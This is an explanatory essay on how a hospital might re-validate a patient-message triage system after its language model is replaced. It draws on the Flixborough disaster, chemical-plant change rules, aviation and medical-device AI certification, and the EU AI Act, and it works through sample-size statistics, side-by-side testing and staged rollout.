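Staff have to decide which of the old test results still count, whether the hospital ordered the change or discovered that its host had made one. A US workplace safety regulation has addressed this question for chemical plants since 1992. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119) lets a plant swap a part without a formal review only if the new part is a "replacement in kind", meaning that it "satisfies the design specification".

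Before making any other change, the plant has to establish the technical reason for it, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, the time it needs and who must authorise it. Workers whose jobs the change affects need training before the process restarts.

The exemption suits a pump, whose specification can list pressure, flow and materials. Nobody can write a comparable specification for a language model. A supplier can state a model's size, context length and licence, but two models that match on all of these can still rate the same message differently. None of the hospital's four swaps would qualify for the exemption. A replacement would come close to qualifying only if it used the same files, serving stack and settings.

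The exemption has a weakness even for mechanical parts. GM's second ignition switch met the torque specification that the first had failed, so under this definition it would have been a replacement in kind, exempt from review. An integrator therefore needs to record even the replacements it doesn't have to review.

### The bypass pipe at Flixborough

Process engineers still use the Flixborough explosion of 1974 to explain why a change must be reviewed before it is made. The chemical works, in the east of England, pumped hot cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol, through six linked reactors under pressure. On 27 March one reactor leaked through a crack about six feet long. The next morning managers decided to remove that reactor and connect its neighbours with a bypass pipe.

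*The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the official inquiry's report, describes how they did it. The two openings were 28 inches wide, but the widest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Because the openings were at different heights, fitters welded three lengths of it into a pipe with two bends. Engineers checked that a straight pipe of that width could carry the flow and withstand the pressure. They made no calculations for the bent pipe, and their only drawing of it was in chalk on the workshop floor. The pipe hung between two bellows, or flexible joints. The manufacturer's guide, which nobody consulted, warned against this arrangement without proper support. The plant was running again by 4 a.m. on 1 April.

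The engineers tested the pipe only for leaks, and only up to 9 kg/cm², just above the normal working pressure of 8.8. The safety valve would not open until 11. The British Standard called for a test above the safety valve's pressure. In the inquiry's view, such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and so prevented the disaster. Calculations put the bellows' likely failure point at 10.3 to 10.4 bar (about 10.5 to 10.6 kg/cm²), between the pressures of the leak test and the safety valve, according to The Chemical Engineer (2024).

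The pipe worked without trouble for two months, then gave way on 1 June while the plant was restarting after repairs. A cloud of cyclohexane vapour exploded and killed 28 people. Nobody knows the final pressure, because the explosion killed everyone in the control room and destroyed the records. The inquiry found that it would have taken a long chain of improbable events for a smaller pipe nearby to burst first, as some experts had argued.

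Two months of operation had shown only that the pipe could withstand the pressures it had met so far. Similarly, the hospital's tests of its rewritten text-preparation module show only that the module handles short messages.

The inquiry found no sign that the managers had knowingly taken a risk. They wanted to restart, the works engineer had left, and no remaining mechanical engineer had the qualifications and authority to insist on proper checks. The inquiry recommended that plants design, build, test and maintain every modification to the same standards as the original.

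### Who approves a changed AI component

Other industries have begun to apply similar rules to AI, but they differ over who should judge a change and when.

| | Who decides | On what evidence | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical plants | The plant, under its own written procedure | A review before the change | The rule on changes has no exception |
| Aviation | The regulator, after the manufacturer's analysis | New tests wherever the change affects earlier results | The regulator can ground aircraft, and airlines can fly without some equipment under conditions agreed in advance |
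| Road vehicles | Mainly the manufacturer | An updated safety argument | The manufacturer recalls or updates the vehicles |
| US medical devices | The regulator approves a plan, which the manufacturer then applies | Tests and pass marks written into the plan | The regulator can relax its usual demands |
| EU AI Act | The system's provider, with an outside assessor for some products | A new assessment after a substantial change | An authority can allow temporary use before the assessment is complete |

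EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing a joint standard, called ED-324 or ARP6983, for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. It is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target date of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026. The first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. It also stops at assurance level C, two levels below the one for functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the European regulator, EASA, is moving toward separate AI requirements for different areas of aviation.

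The draft standard directly addresses moving a trained model to the computer that will run it on the aircraft. Engineers first test the model in the software used to train it. They then write an unambiguous description of every operation in the model and build the aircraft's version from that description. If that version preserves the model's behaviour closely enough, they don't have to repeat the earlier tests.

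Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, work out how close is close enough. For the largest error on the test inputs, their argument comes down to:

error of aircraft version ≤ error of trained model + largest difference between the two

Suppose a landing aid must estimate distance to within 50 metres, and the trained model's worst error in testing was 42 metres. The aircraft's version may differ from the trained model by up to 8 metres on those inputs and still meet the requirement. If the worst error had been 50 metres, the two versions would have to match exactly. Valot and colleagues describe four levels of detail for describing the model, from plain mathematics to the exact use of the processor's hardware. More detail makes the two versions agree more closely but takes more effort.

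The hospital could use the same reasoning if its host disclosed that it was using a lower-precision copy. If the alert threshold is 0.5 and the two copies' probabilities never differ by more than 0.05, only messages that the original scored between 0.45 and 0.55 can cross the threshold, so staff could concentrate their testing on those. But staff can measure differences only on the messages they try, so they could miss a larger one. The two machines that Michelson and colleagues compared differed by more than 0.05 on at least one question.

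When the hardware or software running an approved model changes, EASA's guidance calls for an analysis of which assurance objectives need reassessment. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the earlier certification does not automatically carry over. The US regulator, the FAA, settles new questions about AI case by case. Its early cases include a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot, who can ignore them.

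ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the car industry's safety standards to AI. The manufacturer builds an argument that links each safety requirement to evidence, and revisits it when the model, the data or the driving conditions change. The document is guidance, so no regulator signs off a change under it. But in Europe and other places that apply UN Regulation 156, a manufacturer must check whether a software update affects the vehicle's official approval and, if so, return to the approval authority before releasing the update.

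**Medical devices.** In December 2022 the US Congress authorized the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve some changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, their risks and how they will be tested. For example, the maker of a program that reads X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still finds a stated share of fractures. If the FDA has approved the plan and the retrained program passes, the maker can release it without a new application.

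The FDA expects such plans to be specific, so it would probably not accept a plan to "replace the language model with another". The plan helps with a forced replacement only if the manufacturer foresaw it. The FDA can be more flexible in an emergency. In March 2020, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators, it said it would not object to certain modifications without prior clearance, provided they created no undue risk.

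**The EU AI Act.** The Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law's requirements, after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. This means a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that under general EU product guidance a company need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. A company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

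It is unclear whether a new version of the underlying language model would count as a substantial modification under the EU AI Act, and the Commission's guidelines were still in preparation in June 2026. Schnurr gives the example of a vendor that swaps the model inside a recruitment tool, and says the answer depends on what the first assessment anticipated. A provider therefore has a reason to describe the original system broadly, so that later changes fall within the description. The FDA's insistence on specific plans is a sensible guard against this.

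These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set fixed dates for the delay that the Commission had proposed. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The stand-alone systems include those that triage emergency patients, which might cover the hospital's sorter. Aircraft and cars mostly follow their own laws.

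### What the old part was holding up

Schnurr describes an imaginary hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another, from a different vendor, uses the score to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The first vendor updates its system, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The update may not be a substantial modification, but the alarm system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may perform worse, even though it has not changed.

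A list of changed components is therefore not enough. The integrator also needs a list of safety claims, with everything each one rests on. For the hospital's message sorter, part of it might look like this:

| Safety claim | What it rested on | After swaps A and C |
|---|---|---|
| The sorter catches 98 percent of urgent messages | Model, prompt, text preparation, test messages | Test again |
| It works as well in Spanish as in English | Model, tokenizer, text preparation | Test again in both languages |
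| It reads the end of a long message | Text preparation, host's length limit | Test again with long messages |
| Nurses catch many of its errors | Their experience with the old model | Retrain the nurses and measure again |
| An alert reaches a nurse within a minute | Alert software, network, speed of the model | Time the new model and keep the other results |
| Only nurses on duty can open the queue | Login software | Keep the old result |

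The fourth row is easy to overlook because no file in the system contains the nurses' experience. The last result carries over only if the new module has no access to the login software, which an engineer can check in a few minutes.

### Thirty thousand messages

The two models in swap A each missed 2 percent of urgent messages. Suppose the hospital also requires that the worst errors, such as putting a message about crushing chest pain at the bottom of the queue, occur in fewer than one in 10,000 messages.

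Nurses read a random sample of messages and judge the model's rating of each. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n messages is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, this gives:

p ≈ 3/n

To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, the nurses need about 30,000 messages with no dangerous failures. If they can judge 200 a day, that takes 150 working days. The supplier's 90 days' notice includes about 64 working days, enough for 12,800 messages. Even if none of those showed a dangerous failure, they would support a limit of only about 1 in 4,300. The 180 days the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude would also have been too short at this pace.

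A good model can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the allowed rate, it still has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure in 30,000 messages. After one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the nurses would need roughly 47,400 messages, or 237 working days, to support the same limit.

The formula also assumes that the sample resembles future use. If one message in 100 is about an infant, the 12,800 include about 128, and no failures among those would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 43 for such messages. If nurses judge all the messages between April and June, the sample contains few winter illnesses, just as the bypass pipe's perfect record covered only the pressures at which it had operated.

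Testing cannot practically show that the most critical systems are reliable enough. A common aviation target is less than one failure that could destroy an aircraft per billion flight hours. Supporting that figure takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is some 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for ten thousand copies running day and night. Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that experiments cannot establish such low rates, and that statistical models of how software improves do not solve the problem.

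Ordinary aviation software therefore relies heavily on a controlled development process in which engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement. They cannot trace a neural network's weights this way, which probably helps explain why the draft standard stops at level C.

### Running both models at once

The hospital can learn much more per nurse if it runs the new model alongside the old one, in the same way that differential testing compares two versions of a module. Both models rate every message, but the nurses act only on the old model's ratings. Let d be the share of messages on which the new model makes a dangerous error that the old one avoids. Then:

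e_new ≤ e_old + d

Here e_old and e_new are the old and new models' rates of dangerous error. As in swap A, each of the new model's errors is either shared with the old model or new.

Suppose the hospital receives 5,000 messages a day and the models rate 4 percent of them differently. The nurses can judge these 200 disagreements a day without knowing which model gave which rating, and in ten working days they cover 50,000 messages. If they find no dangerous new errors, d is below about 1 in 17,000. Judging 200 random messages a day for all 64 working days would give a much weaker bound.

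This works only if the hospital has good evidence about e_old, perhaps from years of use. If both models put the same chest pain message at the bottom of the queue, they agree, and no nurse sees it. The hospital also has to finish within the 90 days, so leaving the new prompt until the last week would waste the opportunity.

### Release in stages, with a way back

Next, the hospital lets the new model rate a small random share of messages in live use. At 5 percent, the model rates 250 messages a day, of which the nurses can check 200. A fault that affects one message in 500 would affect ten messages a day on full release, but only one every two days at this stage. The nurses would have a 98 percent chance of catching at least one affected message in ten working days. For a fault that affects one message in 10,000, the chance is only 18 percent. Small stages therefore limit the harm from common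 faults but are likely to miss rare ones.

Staff should decide beforehand what would make them stop, such as a single chest pain message at the bottom of the queue. They also need a system to go back to, and the old language model will be gone after 90 days. The hospital can keep its old text-preparation module, but someone has to check that it still works with the new model.

After that, the fallback is to work without a model. Nurses could read all the messages in the order they arrive. At a minute each, 5,000 messages a day would take about 83 hours of nurses' time, or ten to eleven extra nurses. The hospital could probably manage this for a few days if it had planned for it. Airlines plan similarly with minimum equipment lists, which specify in advance which items an aircraft may fly without, for how long and with what precautions.

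### Paying for a second supplier

An integrator can also do most of this work before it has to. The hospital could qualify a second supplier's model while the first still works, giving the second model its own prompt and tests and running the two side by side for a period.

If judging a message takes three minutes and a nurse's time costs $60 an hour, checking 12,800 messages costs about $38,000, and checking 30,000 costs $90,000. This cost recurs whenever the second supplier releases a new version. Permanently sending 5 percent of real messages to the second model would keep both the evidence and the nurses' experience up to date.

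The benefit depends on how suddenly the first model might disappear. Reading every message by hand costs about $5,000 a day at the same wage, so an unprepared hospital would spend $150,000 over 30 days. A yearly check of 12,800 messages therefore pays for itself if the chance of a sudden loss is above about one in four each year. If the chance is lower, the check costs more than it saves on average, but it still protects patients with urgent symptoms, who would wait longer during those 30 days. The case for the check is weaker if the hospital can rely on 90 days' notice.

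A second supplier is less useful if it depends on the same companies as the first. Two models that run on the same cloud service can become unavailable at the same time, and two built from the same base model may share a fault.

### When waiting is also dangerous

Suppose nurses discover that the old model puts one dangerous message in 2,000 at the bottom of the queue, or 2.5 a day at 5,000 messages a day. Judging 30,000 messages would take 150 working days, or 30 weeks. If the hospital kept the old model for those 30 weeks, about 525 dangerous messages would go to the bottom of the queue. Nurses would catch some of them, but waiting for strong evidence could do more harm than replacing the model on weak evidence.

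Weak evidence can be enough to show which model is safer. Over five working days, the two models rate 25,000 messages side by side. If the nurses find no dangerous new error, then with 95 percent confidence the new model makes fewer than about one such error per 8,300 messages, or 0.6 a day. Staff also collect 30 messages on which the old model is known to have failed. If the new model rates all 30 correctly, then with 95 percent confidence it repeats fewer than a tenth of the old failures, or 0.25 a day. Together, the two bounds come to 0.85 errors a day, about a third of the old rate, and both hold with at least 90 percent confidence.

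Five days of messages may not represent a whole year, and the new model may have faults that nobody has thought to look for. If managers can skip tests by declaring an emergency, they may declare emergencies too often. The US rule for chemical plants avoids this by making no exception for emergencies in its section on changes. A plant can still act quickly, but only by writing a quick procedure that covers the same points.

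At Flixborough, taking out the cracked reactor quickly was the right decision. The mistake was restarting with an untested pipe when the plant could have stayed shut, which would have lost production but not lives. The hospital's decision likewise depends on whether it can safely do without the model. If it can find eleven extra nurses, it should switch the faulty model off and test the new one properly. If it can't, messages will wait for hours in the order they arrived, and the lightly tested new model may well be the safest choice available.

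In that case, testing should continue after the switch. The inquiry found that nobody closely inspected the Flixborough pipe during its two months of service. The hospital's nurses could keep judging 200 random messages a day while patients already benefit from the new model, and after 150 working days they would have the 30,000 cases that they could not wait for before the switch.
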